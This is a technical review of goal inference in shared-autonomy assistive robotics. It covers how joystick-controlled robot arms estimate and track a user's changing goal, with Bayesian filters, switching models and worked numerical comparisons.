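# Tracking a user's changing goal in shared autonomy and assistive robotics

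## What shared autonomy is and why the user's goal moves

In shared autonomy, a person and a program control one robot at the same time. The person steers, usually with a joystick. The program infers the person's goal from the steering and adds its own motion toward that goal. The most common application is robot arms for people who have lost the use of their own, but researchers have also built such systems for surgery, drones and space robotics.

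A man sits in a powered wheelchair with a robot arm mounted on its side, and a cup and a plate stand on the table in front of him. He tilts a two-axis joystick to send the robot's hand towards the cup. After a few seconds the program has enough evidence to help, so it speeds up the hand and starts turning it into position for a grasp. Then he decides to take the plate first. The program's only evidence of this change is that the joystick now leans another way, after several seconds of input that pointed to the cup. Until it updates its estimate of his goal, it keeps adding motion towards the cup, and he has to steer against it. The moment he gave up the cup for the plate is a goal switch. A goal is whatever the user is trying to reach or do now, such as an object to grasp or a step of a longer task.

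In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a review of the field, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues (2026) trace the term "shared control" to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s. Signal delays made it impractical to steer space robots directly, and the robots could not work reliably alone, so engineers designed systems that observed an operator's inputs, inferred the task and acted on it. The term "shared autonomy" came some twenty years later, with a German space robotics experiment called ROTEX, and the two terms now overlap so much that the review treats them as one. The review also counts recent work, covering 195 papers from three leading robotics venues between 2020 and 2024. Assistive robotics was the largest application, with 49 papers, and joysticks and similar direct controls were the most common input, with 54. Inferring the user's goal or intent was a modelling approach in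 22 papers. Only four papers used language as the input, all from 2023 and 2024.

### Why steering an arm needs help

Placing a robot's hand in space takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, and opening or closing the gripper adds a seventh. A joystick supplies only two or three. The usual solution is mode switching, in which the joystick controls one group of the arm's movements at a time and a button selects the next group. A two-axis joystick needs three modes to cover the hand's six degrees of freedom. In *Point and Go*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) still describe mode switching as the control standard for wheelchair-mounted arms.

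Switching between control modes makes an assistive arm tiring to use. Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa (2016), in *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, interviewed three people who used a JACO arm (a commercial assistive arm made by Kinova) at home every day. All three had trouble changing modes and often left tasks such as eating to their caregivers. Kinova employees acknowledged that forgetting which mode the arm is in can be "a real nightmare". The researchers then timed six able-bodied people who used a similar arm to dial a telephone, pour water and unscrew a jar. Changing modes took 17.4% of the task time, at roughly one to three seconds per switch, and the participants got no faster at it over half an hour and more than a hundred switches.

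Some of this burden comes from the layout of the controls, not from goals. Wang and colleagues rearranged the modes so that pushing the joystick forward moves the hand wherever the gripper points. When 11 non-disabled participants did three kitchen tasks, the average time per task fell from 111.9 to 76.8 seconds, and mode switches fell from 11.1 to 7.4. This large gain required no inference about the user, so anyone who claims benefits for goal inference should have to beat it. Inference can go further by removing the need for some users to switch modes. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017), people lined up a fork over one of three bites of food with a two-axis joystick and three modes. With assistance, 8 of the 22 participants never switched modes, because the program turned the fork for them.

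Mode switching also makes a change of goal harder to detect. Herlant and colleagues measured the time lost to a mode change as how long the joystick stood still. A program that reads only the joystick gets no information about the user's goal during that time. If the man at the table has to change modes before he can move towards the plate, his new goal first shows up as a pause in the joystick input.

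### Why systems infer the goal instead of asking

The program could ask the user for the goal, and sometimes that would work. Participants in the feeding study did say aloud which bite they wanted, so that the experimenters could tell whether they got it. Javdani and colleagues object that many goals have no name, since a person can put a cup down anywhere on a table or want a bite of food cut to any size. They also cite earlier findings that people and robots work together less well when the person has to spell things out. Jain and Argall (2018), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, add that such demands can increase the user's mental load. Neither team tested asking against inferring, so for a table with three objects on it, the case for inferring is weaker than it appears in the literature. The case is stronger when the goal changes, because the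 user would have to announce every change while steering.

### The control loop

A shared-autonomy program runs through the same cycle many times a second (50 times in the system of Javdani and colleagues).

1. The user gives an input, such as a tilt of the joystick to the left.
2. The program updates its belief, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible goals. A tilt that would bring the hand closer to the plate raises the plate's probability and lowers the cup's.
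3. The program chooses a motion in the light of that belief, and the arm moves.
4. The arm is now somewhere else. The user sees this, the program registers it, and the next input follows.

The possible goals come from a list called the goal set, which in the example above contains the cup and the plate. The belief assigns probability only to goals in this set. If the man reaches for a napkin, which is not in the set, the program will still treat his movements as evidence about whether he wants the cup or the plate, unless it separately checks for inputs that fit neither.

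For the third step the program needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. A policy for the cup, for example, says how to move the hand towards the cup from wherever the hand happens to be. There are two common ways of turning such policies into help. In blending, the program picks the likeliest goal, computes the command that would serve it, and has the arm execute a weighted average of that command and the user's:

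executed command = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

The assistance weight α runs from 0, where the person steers alone, to 1, where the program does. Many systems raise α as the belief about the person's goal grows more certain. The other approach, which Javdani and colleagues call the policy method, looks for an action that does well across the whole belief, without first picking one goal. They approximate this with hindsight optimization. If the cup and the plate are about equally likely goals and both lie ahead, moving forward helps with either.

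Under both methods, the arm's next movement depends on the belief, and the belief depends on what the user did earlier. A change of goal causes trouble because the program needs its record of the user's past actions to help, and after the change much of that record is about something the user no longer wants.

### Four kinds of change

The man who turned from the cup to the plate changed his mind. In a study by Herlant and colleagues, some participants also changed their minds mid-motion about where to grasp an object, and said so aloud. The researchers considered this a nuisance for their model of mode switching, and their next experiment used a simulated robot on a flat map with a single fixed target. A program is unlikely to predict a change of mind, since nothing in the scene has to happen first. It can assign some probability to a switch at any moment, then wait for the user's inputs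 to indicate one.

The move from one subtask to the next is much easier to predict. Someone who has just opened an oven, for example, will probably put food in it. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, by Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), a language model proposes a new set of goals as the task goes on, so that when a hand is holding a sponge, "clean the plate" is a likely next goal and "put it in the microwave" is an unlikely one. A simpler method can be enough. In a gift-wrapping experiment by Javdani and colleagues, a person tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped them, and the method removed each goal from the list once it was done. In such cases a robot can predict roughly what the next goal will be, and it can predict roughly when the goal will change by detecting that the current subtask is ending.

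Corrections can also look like changes of goal. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, point out that joystick users overshoot their intended path or push the stick the wrong way, then correct themselves. Suppose the user has wanted the cup all along, but a slip carries the hand towards the plate. The program may already have shifted its estimate towards the plate, so the correction looks like a switch from plate to cup. Sometimes the slip is in the choice itself, as when a user goes for an unstable grasp and has to try another, and then the goal really does change. A designer can make the program slower to react to slips. Jain and Argall, for example, average the user's inputs over two seconds, partly to smooth out corrective movements. But the program then also takes longer to detect a real change of mind. Because a correction and a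 goal switch can begin with the same joystick movement, no filter that uses only joystick input can entirely avoid this delay while still ignoring slips.

The robot's own behaviour can also change what the user wants. Nikolaidis and colleagues studied this with two bottles on a table. The user heads for the left one, but the program has information that the right one is the better choice, perhaps because the left is too heavy. If the arm starts moving right, some users will go along with it and others will insist on the left. The researchers define a user's adaptability as the probability that the user adopts the goal the robot seems to be pursuing. Their program estimates this during the task, guiding adaptable users to the right-hand bottle and giving way to stubborn ones. In their model of shared autonomy, only the robot's actions move the arm, so a program that optimised task performance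 alone would head for the better bottle whatever the user did. They therefore added a penalty for moving against the user's goal. In an experiment with 51 participants, this approach improved the team's performance compared with a robot that always followed the user's preference, and trust stayed high.

A robot can predict this kind of change better than any other, because it can estimate how likely the user is to follow each action it might take. It is harder to decide whether the robot should cause the change. The experiment assumed that the program was right about which bottle was better. If the program is wrong, the same method leads the more accommodating users away from a good choice. The effect can also be unintended. Hagenow and colleagues imagine a robot that makes coffee well and tea badly, whose owner ends up drinking more coffee. They note that such long-term effects are still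 poorly understood.

A user can change their inputs in response to the robot without changing their goal. Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, start from their earlier finding that people explore how an assistance program behaves and then adjust their inputs to get the result they want. A sharp push away from the cup may mean that the user wants the plate, or that they want to approach the cup from the other side and have learned that the program requires forceful input.

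### The fixed-goal assumption

Much of the field has assumed that the user's goal does not change. Javdani and colleagues state explicitly that the user has one goal, for instance a particular bite of food, and keeps it until the end. They leave open how the user will get there, so a person may change from one grasp of the same cup to another. They also assume that the user does not change goals or inputs in response to the assistance. Assuming a fixed goal makes inference simpler, because every input since the start is evidence about the same goal, and the program can multiply that evidence together regardless of its age. Javdani and colleagues called the adaptability model more general than their own, but computationally intractable for an arm that moves continuously.

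The assumption was also close to true in their teleoperation experiments, because each trial ended once the participant had picked up one object or speared one bite. Such short trials are typical. Most of the experiments Hagenow and colleagues reviewed took less than an hour. But someone who lives with a robotic arm for years will violate the assumption every day.

A program built on the original formulation can still respond to a new goal because it recomputes its action at every step. In the gift-wrapping experiment, the robot re-planned when the person turned to a different box. But the program's belief about the user's goal still gives full weight to inputs from before the change. Aronson and Short note that the original formulation rules out goal changes. They examine what happens when users change goals anyway, and find that the result depends on how long the user had been pursuing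 the old goal.

The assumption that the user's goal stays fixed was never universal. Javdani and colleagues themselves list work from 2003 onwards that used hidden Markov models, a standard tool for tracking a hidden state that changes over time, to follow a user's current subtask or intent. Nikolaidis and colleagues dropped the fixed goal in 2017, and Jain and Argall included the possibility of a goal switch in their belief update a year later. The assumption that the set of possible goals stays the same from start to finish has lasted longer. It was still common enough in 2026 for Fu and colleagues to present its removal as their main contribution. A program can drop the first assumption and keep the second. Jain and Argall, for example, let the user switch freely among the objects on the list but take the list as given.

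## Reading a goal from the user's inputs

When the man at the table gives up the cup for the plate, he moves the joystick differently, and the program has to work back from that movement to the goal. For this it needs an observation model, which is an estimate of how likely each input would be under each goal. Bayes' rule turns those estimates into a new belief:

P(goal | input) ∝ P(input | goal) × P(goal)

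P(goal) is the belief before the input, and ∝ means that the program rescales the results so that the probabilities of all the goals add up to one. With two goals, odds are easier to work with. The new odds of cup against plate are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the input if he wants the cup divided by its probability if he wants the plate. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each input adds its log-likelihood ratio to the log-odds, which are zero when the goals are equally likely. An input that is equally likely under both goals leaves the log-odds unchanged.

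### The noisily rational user

Most observation models in this field assume a noisily rational user, who tends to make inputs that serve the goal and makes small mistakes more often than large ones. Jain and Argall write this as

P(u | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q_g(s, u))

Here u is the input, s is the arm's current position, and Q_g(s, u) is the value, for goal g, of making that input now and acting as well as possible afterwards. A higher Q is better. The rationality index β sets how strongly the user favours good inputs. At β = 0, all inputs are equally likely whatever the goal, so they never change the belief. As β goes to infinity, the user always makes the best input, and a single mistake would reduce the probability of the true goal to zero.

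Suppose the cup is 45° to the left of straight ahead from the robot's hand, and the plate is 45° to the right. The user can push left, forward, right or back. Let β be 1, and let Q be the cosine of the angle between the push and the direction of the goal, so Q is 1 for a push straight at the goal and −1 for a push directly away from it.

| Push | Q for cup | Q for plate | Probability if cup | Probability if plate | Log-likelihood ratio |
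|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.402 | 0.098 | +1.41 |
| Forward | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.402 | 0.402 | 0 |
| Right | −0.71 | 0.71 | 0.098 | 0.402 | −1.41 |
| Back | −0.71 | −0.71 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0 |

If the belief starts at 50% for each goal, one push to the left raises the cup's probability to 80%. With β = 3, the same push would raise it to about 99%, and with β = 0.2, only to 57%. A push forward does not change the belief, whatever the value of β.

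A value of β means little without the scale of Q. Jain and Argall fitted β to data from a pilot experiment and got 0.045. Their Q depends on the angle between the user's command and the robot's, but the paper gives no unit for it. A push at right angles to the robot's command would be about 2% as likely as a perfectly aligned one if the angle is in degrees, but 93% as likely if it is in radians, which would mean the user pushes almost at random. They also call Q a cost but give it a plus sign, and their printed formula for "cosine similarity" is an arccosine, which is the angle itself. Taken literally, this would make pushes away from the goal the most likely, so the working system presumably used the opposite sign.

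### The maximum-entropy version

In Jain and Argall's formula, the user may err now but acts perfectly afterwards. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015), which presents the first version of the system described above, models the user as noisy throughout. It uses maximum-entropy inverse optimal control, a method for inferring from people's behaviour which costs they are trying to keep low. In this model, the probability of a whole sequence of positions and inputs falls exponentially with its total cost.

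To turn that into actual probabilities, the program would have to add up the terms for every possible sequence. Because the cost of a sequence is the sum of the costs of its steps, it can work backwards from the end instead:

Q_g(x, u) = C_g(x, u) + V_g(x′)

V_g(x) = softmin over u of Q_g(x, u) = −log ∫ exp(−Q_g(x, u)) du

P(u | x, g) = exp(V_g(x) − Q_g(x, u))

C_g is the cost of one step, x is the arm's state and x′ is the state the input leads to. Q is the cost of making this input and then continuing with noisy inputs. V is a soft minimum of Q over all available inputs, so inputs with a low Q count most and those with a high Q still count a little. An input is improbable if its Q is far above V.

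The two models use opposite signs for Q. In exp(βQ), Q is a value, so good inputs have a high Q, whereas both terms in exp(V − Q) are costs, so good inputs have a low Q. Replacing each cost with its negative gives the second formula the same shape as the first with β = 1, because exp(V) only makes the probabilities add up to one. The size of the costs then has the same effect as β, so doubling every cost makes the assumed user more rational. Papers on the same system use both conventions. *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation* (Aronson and Admoni, 2022), for instance, writes its observation model as exp(Q), with Q as a value. Combining formulas from two papers without checking the sign can produce a program that infers the wrong goal from every input.

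Working backwards through every state is too slow for an arm that moves continuously in six dimensions. Javdani and colleagues therefore use an approximation from Dragan and Srinivasa's *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013). If the penalty for straying from the best path has the same curvature everywhere, an ordinary minimum can replace the soft one. They also choose a simple penalty for each moment of movement, which is constant while the hand is far from its target and falls linearly to zero over the last stretch. The value of any position is then the total penalty for going straight to the target, which a formula gives directly. This makes each update fast enough for the 2017 system to run at 50 cycles a second. When an object has several possible grasps (a ball in one of their illustrations has 16), the program takes a soft minimum over all of them, so a push towards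 any grasp of a cup counts in favour of the cup.

With this cost, V is proportional to distance when the hand is far from both goals, as it is over most of the tabletop. The log-likelihood ratio of a push then depends only on how much more the push shortens the distance to one goal than to the other. If we ignore the hand's rotation, this ratio is a constant times the difference between two cosines, as in the table above.

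### Distance and direction

Many systems skip the cost function and use evidence that is easier to compute, most commonly distance. In one version of Jain and Argall's program, the likelihood of a goal falls exponentially with its distance from the hand. An older rule, which they included for comparison, sets the confidence in a goal at 1 when the hand is at the goal and reduces it linearly to 0 at one metre, the full reach of their robot arm.

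The hand's distance from each goal is a poor signal of a goal switch. If the hand is next to the cup when the user decides on the plate, it stays nearer the cup until it crosses the midpoint. The cosine between the user's command and the command the robot would give for each goal reverses as soon as the joystick does. This fast response also makes the cosine more sensitive to accidental joystick movements, and its usefulness depends on the robot having a route to each goal that resembles the one the user would take.

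Jain and Argall's fuller version multiplies the two likelihoods, which assumes that distance and direction are independent for a given goal. They are not quite independent, because the user's earlier pushes brought the hand near the cup, and the program counts those pushes again through the hand's position at every later step. Gopinath and Argall (2020), in *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, combine the direction of the hand's travel, the agreement between the user's and the robot's rotation commands, and distance.

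The models also treat an idle joystick differently, which matters because users let go of the stick to change control modes. In the original maximum-entropy formula, doing nothing can shift the belief in a way that depends on where the arm is. Aronson, Almutlak and Admoni, in *Inferring Goals with Gaze during Teleoperated Manipulation*, use a corrected version that compares each input with no input, so a pause leaves the belief unchanged. Gopinath and Argall let the belief drift back towards equal probabilities during a pause, reasoning that old information goes out of date. If the man at the table stops to change modes before moving towards the plate, the corrected formula keeps the belief in the cup as it was, while Gopinath and Argall's method starts to lower it.

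### When the robot counts its own motion

Many earlier systems compared only the hand's starting position with its current one and ignored the inputs in between. That works if the user alone moves the arm. Once the robot helps, a belief in the cup makes the robot move the hand towards the cup, the hand is then closer to the cup, and the program counts the change as further evidence for the cup. Javdani and colleagues pointed out this positive feedback and removed it by multiplying together only the probabilities of the user's inputs:

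P(inputs | g) = P(u₁ | x₁, g) × P(u₂ | x₂, g) × …

The robot's motion still affects the positions x₁, x₂ and so on that the program uses to interpret each input, but the program no longer treats the motion itself as evidence of the user's goal.

The fault does the most harm after a goal switch, because the robot keeps producing evidence for the old goal while the user steers away from it. Any system that uses distance can have this fault, including both versions of Jain and Argall's program. They did not test how much difference it made.

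The repair also leaves a second loop in place, in which users react to what the robot does and the program then takes those reactions as input. Dragan and Srinivasa listed this loop between prediction and user behaviour among the field's open challenges.

### How much each input reveals

The average log-likelihood ratio between two goals measures how fast a belief can move. Call it d, the evidence per step:

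d = average of log [ P(u | s, true goal) / P(u | s, other goal) ]

The average is over the inputs the user makes while pursuing the true goal. In the example with the cup and the plate 45° to either side, a user who wants the cup pushes left with probability 0.402 and right, by mistake, with probability 0.098. The other two pushes don't change the odds, so d = 0.402 × 1.41 − 0.098 × 1.41 = 0.43. To go from even odds to 95%, the log-odds must rise from 0 to 2.94, which takes about seven pushes on average.

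If the cup and the plate are further away, so that each is only 10° off the straight line ahead, the same calculation gives d = 0.024, and reaching 95% takes over 120 pushes. If both goals lie in the same direction, d is zero. A user who switches between them keeps making the same inputs, so no program that uses only those inputs can detect the switch.

Predicting the goal late often does no harm. Aronson and Admoni explain why with a point robot that starts on the left of a map and has to reach one of two goals on the right, one above the other. At the start, the best motion is to the right for either goal, so the user's input doesn't show which goal they want, and the program doesn't need that information yet. Next to the goals, the best motion is up or down, and the user's input shows which. Between these two stages, the robot could already move diagonally towards the user's goal, but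 the user is still pushing to the right. An earlier prediction would improve the help only in this middle stage.

They also prove that a noisily rational user rarely leaves the program in that position when it matters. Regret is the value lost by taking some action instead of the best one. If R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest regrets among the wrong actions, and there are n actions, then once R_min is large enough

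expected regret ≤ R_max / (1 + exp(R_min) / (n − 1))

As the loss from a mistake grows, the chance that the user makes one shrinks exponentially, so the expected loss goes to zero unless R_max itself grows exponentially. This result concerns what a single input reveals. If the user switches goals, a strong belief in the old goal means that the loss from a mistake must be larger before one input is enough to correct that belief.

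The proof fails for a user who cannot make the best input. Mode switching puts users in this position, because the robot can move the hand sideways and turn it at the same time, while the user has to do one after the other. While moving the hand forward, even a perfectly rational user gives no sign of which way it should turn. So d is often close to zero just when the information would help the program.

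### Getting more evidence

Gopinath and Argall's algorithm raises d by choosing the control mode. When the user presses a button, the algorithm simulates a steady movement in both directions along each of the arm's axes and predicts how the belief would change. It gives a high score to axes where the movement would make one goal stand out as more likely than the rest, adds up the scores of the axes in each mode, and switches the arm to the mode with the highest total. In the example above, it would favour a mode that includes left and right movement over one that only moves the hand forward and back.

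Eight people tried this with a two-axis joystick and with a head array, a headrest with three switches that moves the arm along one axis at a time. With the head array they needed significantly fewer button presses. With the joystick they made fewer mode switches by hand, but their requests for help offset the reduction. Completion times did not differ, and the success rate was 92.5% with the algorithm against 97.9% without it. Nearly all the failures came in the harder task, pouring out a cup and then putting it down. The algorithm took 2 to 2.5 seconds to choose a mode, a long wait in trials of 10 to 40 seconds, and people sometimes switched out of the chosen mode without using it. They also made most of their requests early in a trial, and someone who changed goal later would have to remember to ask again.

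The user's gaze is another source of evidence. People usually look at an object before they reach for it, so a glance at the plate could reveal a switch before the joystick moves. Aronson and colleagues tested gaze on recordings of people using a joystick to spear one of three marshmallows with a robot arm. They divided the gaze into fixations, labelled each one by hand with the object the person was looking at, and had a program compare the sequence with patterns learned for each goal. By the end of the trial, the program had picked the right marshmallow in 67% of 64 trials, compared with 53% using the joystick and 33% by chance. Its accuracy was 59% on people whose data it had not trained on. Gaze also revealed the goal earlier, since the joystick inputs for different marshmallows only began to differ about halfway through. But people watched the robot most of the time. Only 16% of fixations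 were on a marshmallow, and in 10% of trials the person never looked at one.

Aronson and Admoni then used gaze to control the assistance while 12 people picked up one of two cups. They designed the task so that joystick input would not indicate the goal at first. In 21 of the 47 trials that combined gaze and joystick, gaze gave a prediction within the first 20 seconds. Those trials were shorter and took less input than trials with the joystick alone. This comparison may overstate the benefit of gaze, because people who look at their goal early may also be quicker for other reasons. Across all 47 trials, adding gaze brought no improvement. Gaze alone was slower than the joystick.

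Gaze alone also brought back the feedback problem, even though the program used only the user's own signals. If someone glanced at the wrong cup, the robot headed for it. The person then watched the hand and the wrong cup to avoid a collision, which strengthened the wrong prediction, and even full joystick input the other way did not correct it. Participants called the robot "adversarial", and some gave up and changed their goal to suit it. Gaze would be safer as an early hint that the program drops once the joystick inputs become informative. Aronson and Admoni suggest this scheme but did not test it. Neither gaze experiment asked people to change goals partway through, so they don't show whether a glance could reveal a switch early.

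A program can also get more out of the inputs it already has by modelling slips. A low β allows for mistakes by treating every input as weak evidence. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, model the particular mistakes that each person makes. They worked with a sip-and-puff device, which a user controls by breathing in or out through a tube, either hard or softly. Their model separates the movement the user wants, the breath the user means to make, and the breath the device measures:

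P(movement | measured breath) ∝ P(movement) × Σ P(measured breath | intended breath) × P(intended breath | movement)

The sum runs over the four possible breaths. The researchers estimated the last two terms for each participant from separate tests of how well the person remembered the controls and how accurately they produced each breath. When the program classified a command as a slip with high confidence, it either blocked the command or replaced it with the likely intended one. Ten people steered a simulated robot along set paths, and replacing slips improved their times and success rates. Blocking slips led to the longest times, partly because people repeated the blocked command.

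The program in that experiment already had the route, so the study tested whether it could correct commands, not whether it could infer goals. The same model could still help infer goals. If a user often puffs hard when meaning to puff softly, one hard puff is weaker evidence of a changed goal than an input the user rarely makes by accident.

Smoothing is the simplest way to reduce the effect of slips, but it delays the response when the user changes goals. Suppose the system uses Jain and Argall's two-second moving average, and the user switches from a full push one way to a full push the other way. For the first second, the average still points toward the old goal because most of the window contains the old push. The average reaches zero after one second and matches the new push after two. A one-second window halves both times but removes less jitter.

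Smoothing also makes successive observations overlap. At 50 cycles a second, two neighbouring two-second averages share 99 of their 100 readings, yet the usual belief update counts each as independent evidence. Even without smoothing, a joystick held to the left for a second is closer to one decision than to fifty. A low fitted β can partly offset this overcounting by giving each observation less weight. If β is too high for the rate of updates, the probability assigned to the cup rises close to 1 within a fraction of a second, and when the user turns to the plate, his inputs first have to bring that probability back down.

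## How the model of goal change sets the delay

The time that a user's new inputs take to undo an old belief depends on the transition model, which is the program's estimate of how the goal changes from one time step to the next. If the goal never changes in that model, the man turning from the cup to the plate has to cancel every earlier push toward the cup. If the model allows him to switch at any moment, the program never assigns the cup such a high probability, and a few pushes toward the plate are enough to change its estimate. However, a few accidental pushes are then enough to change it too.

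### The switching filter

Bayes' rule, as the previous section used it, takes the old belief as the starting point for each new input. That is correct only if the user still has the same goal as one step earlier. If he may have switched in between, the program first has to work out what its old belief implies about his goal now. A switching filter does this in three operations per step:

1. Predict: b̄ₜ(g) = Σ P(gₜ = g | gₜ₋₁ = g′) × bₜ₋₁(g′), summed over all goals g′ that the user may have had before.
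2. Multiply each b̄ₜ(g) by the likelihood of the new input, P(uₜ | sₜ, g).
3. Normalize, so that the probabilities add up to one again.

This is the standard update for a hidden Markov model whose hidden state is the goal. It is this simple because it makes two assumptions that aren't quite true of a person using a joystick. The first is that, given the goal and the arm's position, an input doesn't depend on earlier inputs. The second is that the next goal depends only on the current one, not on how long the user has pursued it.

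Jain and Argall reduce the transition model to one number, the switch probability Δ. With n goals on the list,

P(gₜ = i | gₜ₋₁ = j) = 1 − Δ if i = j, and Δ/(n − 1) otherwise.

In this model, the user has n possible goals, keeps the current one with probability 1 − Δ, and otherwise switches to one of the others, each equally likely. After the prediction, every goal therefore has a probability between Δ/(n − 1) and 1 − Δ, however one-sided the past evidence was. The lower limit shortens the delay in recognizing a new goal, because that goal's probability never has to climb back from almost zero.

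At Δ = 0, the prediction leaves the belief unchanged, which gives the fixed-goal filter. At Δ = (n − 1)/n, which is 0.5 for two goals and 0.75 for four, the prediction makes every goal equally likely, so the belief depends only on the latest input. Jain and Argall set Δ to 0.1. They fitted the rationality index β to pilot data but don't describe a similar fit for Δ.

### A probability per step needs a clock

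The chance that a user stays with a goal for exactly m steps is (1 − Δ)^(m−1) × Δ, so the mean stay is 1/Δ steps, or ten steps when Δ = 0.1. If the program updates once a second, the assumed user changes goal every ten seconds on average, which is plausible for someone clearing a table. At 50 updates a second, the same Δ means a change every 0.2 seconds on average.

To keep an assumed stay of T seconds at f updates per second, a designer has to set Δ = 1/(f × T). For a stay of ten seconds at 50 updates per second, Δ is 0.002. A published value of Δ is therefore of little use for working out the assumed stay unless the update rate is also given, and moving a filter to a faster control loop without changing Δ shortens that stay.

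The mistake is clearest when the user pauses. If the program treats an idle joystick as equally likely under both goals, only the prediction changes the belief, and each prediction multiplies the belief's distance from 50% by 1 − 2Δ. A user who changes control modes lets go of the stick for one to three seconds. At 50 updates a second and Δ = 0.1, one second of this returns the belief to almost exactly 50%. At Δ = 0.002, a belief of 95% falls to about 80% in two seconds, which seems a reasonable amount of doubt about someone who has stopped to press a button.

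Without input, this kind of filter's belief settles at the stationary distribution of the transition model, which is the share of time the modelled user would spend on each goal in the long run. Gopinath and Argall object that this distribution need not be uniform, so it could bias the program towards some goals. The objection does not apply to Jain and Argall's version, because their transition model treats all goals alike and so has a uniform stationary distribution. Where some goals really are more common than others, the designer may want the belief to drift towards them.

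Their own alternative describes the belief with a differential equation. Leaving out its term for transitions between goals, it reads

dp/dt = (1/τ) × (1/n − p) + (effect of the input)

where the time constant τ sets how fast the belief returns to uniform. After a pause of length τ, 37% of the distance from uniform is left. They compared it with a recursive Bayesian filter that allows for goal transitions and with the older memory-based method, which assumes a single goal and judges it from the starting and current positions. In 500 simulated trials, a point robot moved among three to five goals, and the simulation drew a new goal every five to eight steps. The differential equation picked the right goal 87.46% of the time and the recursive filter 87.43%, against 59.15% for the memory-based method.

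The tie is weaker evidence than it seems that the two methods perform equally well, because the accuracy figures exclude all the time when the simulated user gave no command, and the methods differ during those pauses. The memory-based method's 59% probably has more than one cause, since the method relies on distance, which is slow to reveal a change of goal. The simulation does support the claim that allowing for goal changes matters much more than the choice of mechanism. However, its go changes came in quick succession, and its inputs must have been very informative, since a filter that is right 87% of the time under such conditions can lag by only about one step after each change.

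### The fixed-goal filter as an integrator

Aronson and Short analyse the fixed-goal filter as an engineer would analyse a machine that the user has to control. They write ℓₜ for the list of the goals' log-probabilities and vₜ for the log-likelihoods of the latest input. Apart from the normalization, the update is then

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + vₜ

In control theory this is a pure integrator, a system whose state is the running total of its inputs, so a constant input makes the state grow without limit. If the user pushes steadily towards the cup, the log-odds of cup against plate rise by the same amount at every step, even long after the probability is so close to 1 that its change is not visible. When he turns to the plate, he has to undo the whole rise, so the effort needed to change the program's estimate is proportional to the effort he spent on the old goal.

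The delay has no upper bound. Someone who has steered towards one object for ten seconds may have to steer towards another for ten seconds before the program follows. The delay can even become permanent if the program stores probabilities instead of their logarithms. With evidence of 0.5 per step and 50 steps a second, about 30 seconds of steady input towards one object make the other's probability too small for double-precision arithmetic to represent. The computer rounds it to zero, and no later input can raise it.

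Aronson and Short propose to multiply the old total by a factor k between 0 and 1 at each step:

ℓₜ = kℓₜ₋₁ + vₜ

Aronson and Short suggest adding a leak, so that evidence from m steps ago counts only kᵐ as much as new evidence. Under a constant input, the total then levels off, and the input needed to change it stays bounded. They also suggest a term that responds to the change in the user's input, vₜ − vₜ₋₁. By itself, this term would help little, because the changes cancel when summed over time, leaving only the latest input. When the user turns, the total shifts once by a fixed amount, which shortens the delay by a constant number of steps, but the delay still grows with the time spent on the old goal. They leave the evaluation of both ideas to future user studies.

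### Two goals and one switch

A small, noise-free example lets us compare these designs. There are two goals, A and B, and the belief starts at even odds. Every input adds d = 0.5 to the log-odds of whichever goal the user is pursuing. The user pursues A for 20 steps and then switches to B. The detection delay is the number of inputs the program needs after the switch to rate B above A.

For the fixed-goal filter, the log-odds of A against B are 20 × 0.5 = 10 at the switch, which gives A a probability of 0.99995. Each input towards B lowers the log-odds by 0.5, so the two goals are equally likely after 20 inputs and B is more likely after 21.

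The switching filter is easiest to follow in odds. If o is the odds of A against B, one step of the filter while the user pursues A is

o → e^0.5 × [(1 − Δ)o + Δ] / [Δo + (1 − Δ)]

The fraction is the prediction and e^0.5 ≈ 1.649 is the input. When the user pursues B, the factor is e^−0.5 ≈ 0.607 instead. The odds stop rising when a step leaves them unchanged. For Δ = 0.1, setting both sides equal gives the quadratic equation

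0.1o² − 0.584o − 0.165 = 0

with the solution o = 6.11, or a probability of 0.859. The filter is there, to three decimals, well before the 20 steps are over, and no further input of this strength can take it higher. After the switch, three steps suffice:

- The first prediction lowers the probability of A from 0.859 to 0.787, and the input lowers it to 0.692.
- The second prediction gives 0.654 and the input 0.534.
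- The third gives 0.527 and then 0.403, so B is ahead.

By the same calculation, the odds can reach at most 64.2 when Δ = 0.01, which is a probability of 0.985, and the delay is seven steps. When Δ = 0.001, the probability before the switch is 0.998 and the delay is 11 steps.

For the leak, the log-odds after N steps on A are d × (1 − kᴺ)/(1 − k). After m further steps on B they are

[d/(1 − k)] × [kᵐ(2 − kᴺ) − 1]

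B is ahead once kᵐ(2 − kᴺ) falls below 1, regardless of the strength of the evidence, d. For k = 0.9 and a long time on A, this condition becomes 0.9ᵐ < 0.5, which first holds at m = 7. After only 20 steps on A, the accumulated evidence for A is still slightly below its limit, so B moves ahead one step sooner, at m = 6.

An even simpler method is to cap the belief. Fu and colleagues do this as one part of a larger system, keeping every goal's probability at or below 0.95. In the example, a probability of 0.95 corresponds to log-odds of log 19 = 2.94. Each input shifts the log-odds by 0.5, so B is ahead after six inputs (2.94/0.5 = 5.9).

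The table shows the probability of A after each input that follows the switch.

| Inputs since the switch | Fixed-goal | Δ = 0.1 | Δ = 0.01 | Leak, k = 0.9 | Cap at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.859 | 0.985 | 0.988 | 0.950 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.692 | 0.959 | 0.969 | 0.920 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.534 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.875 |
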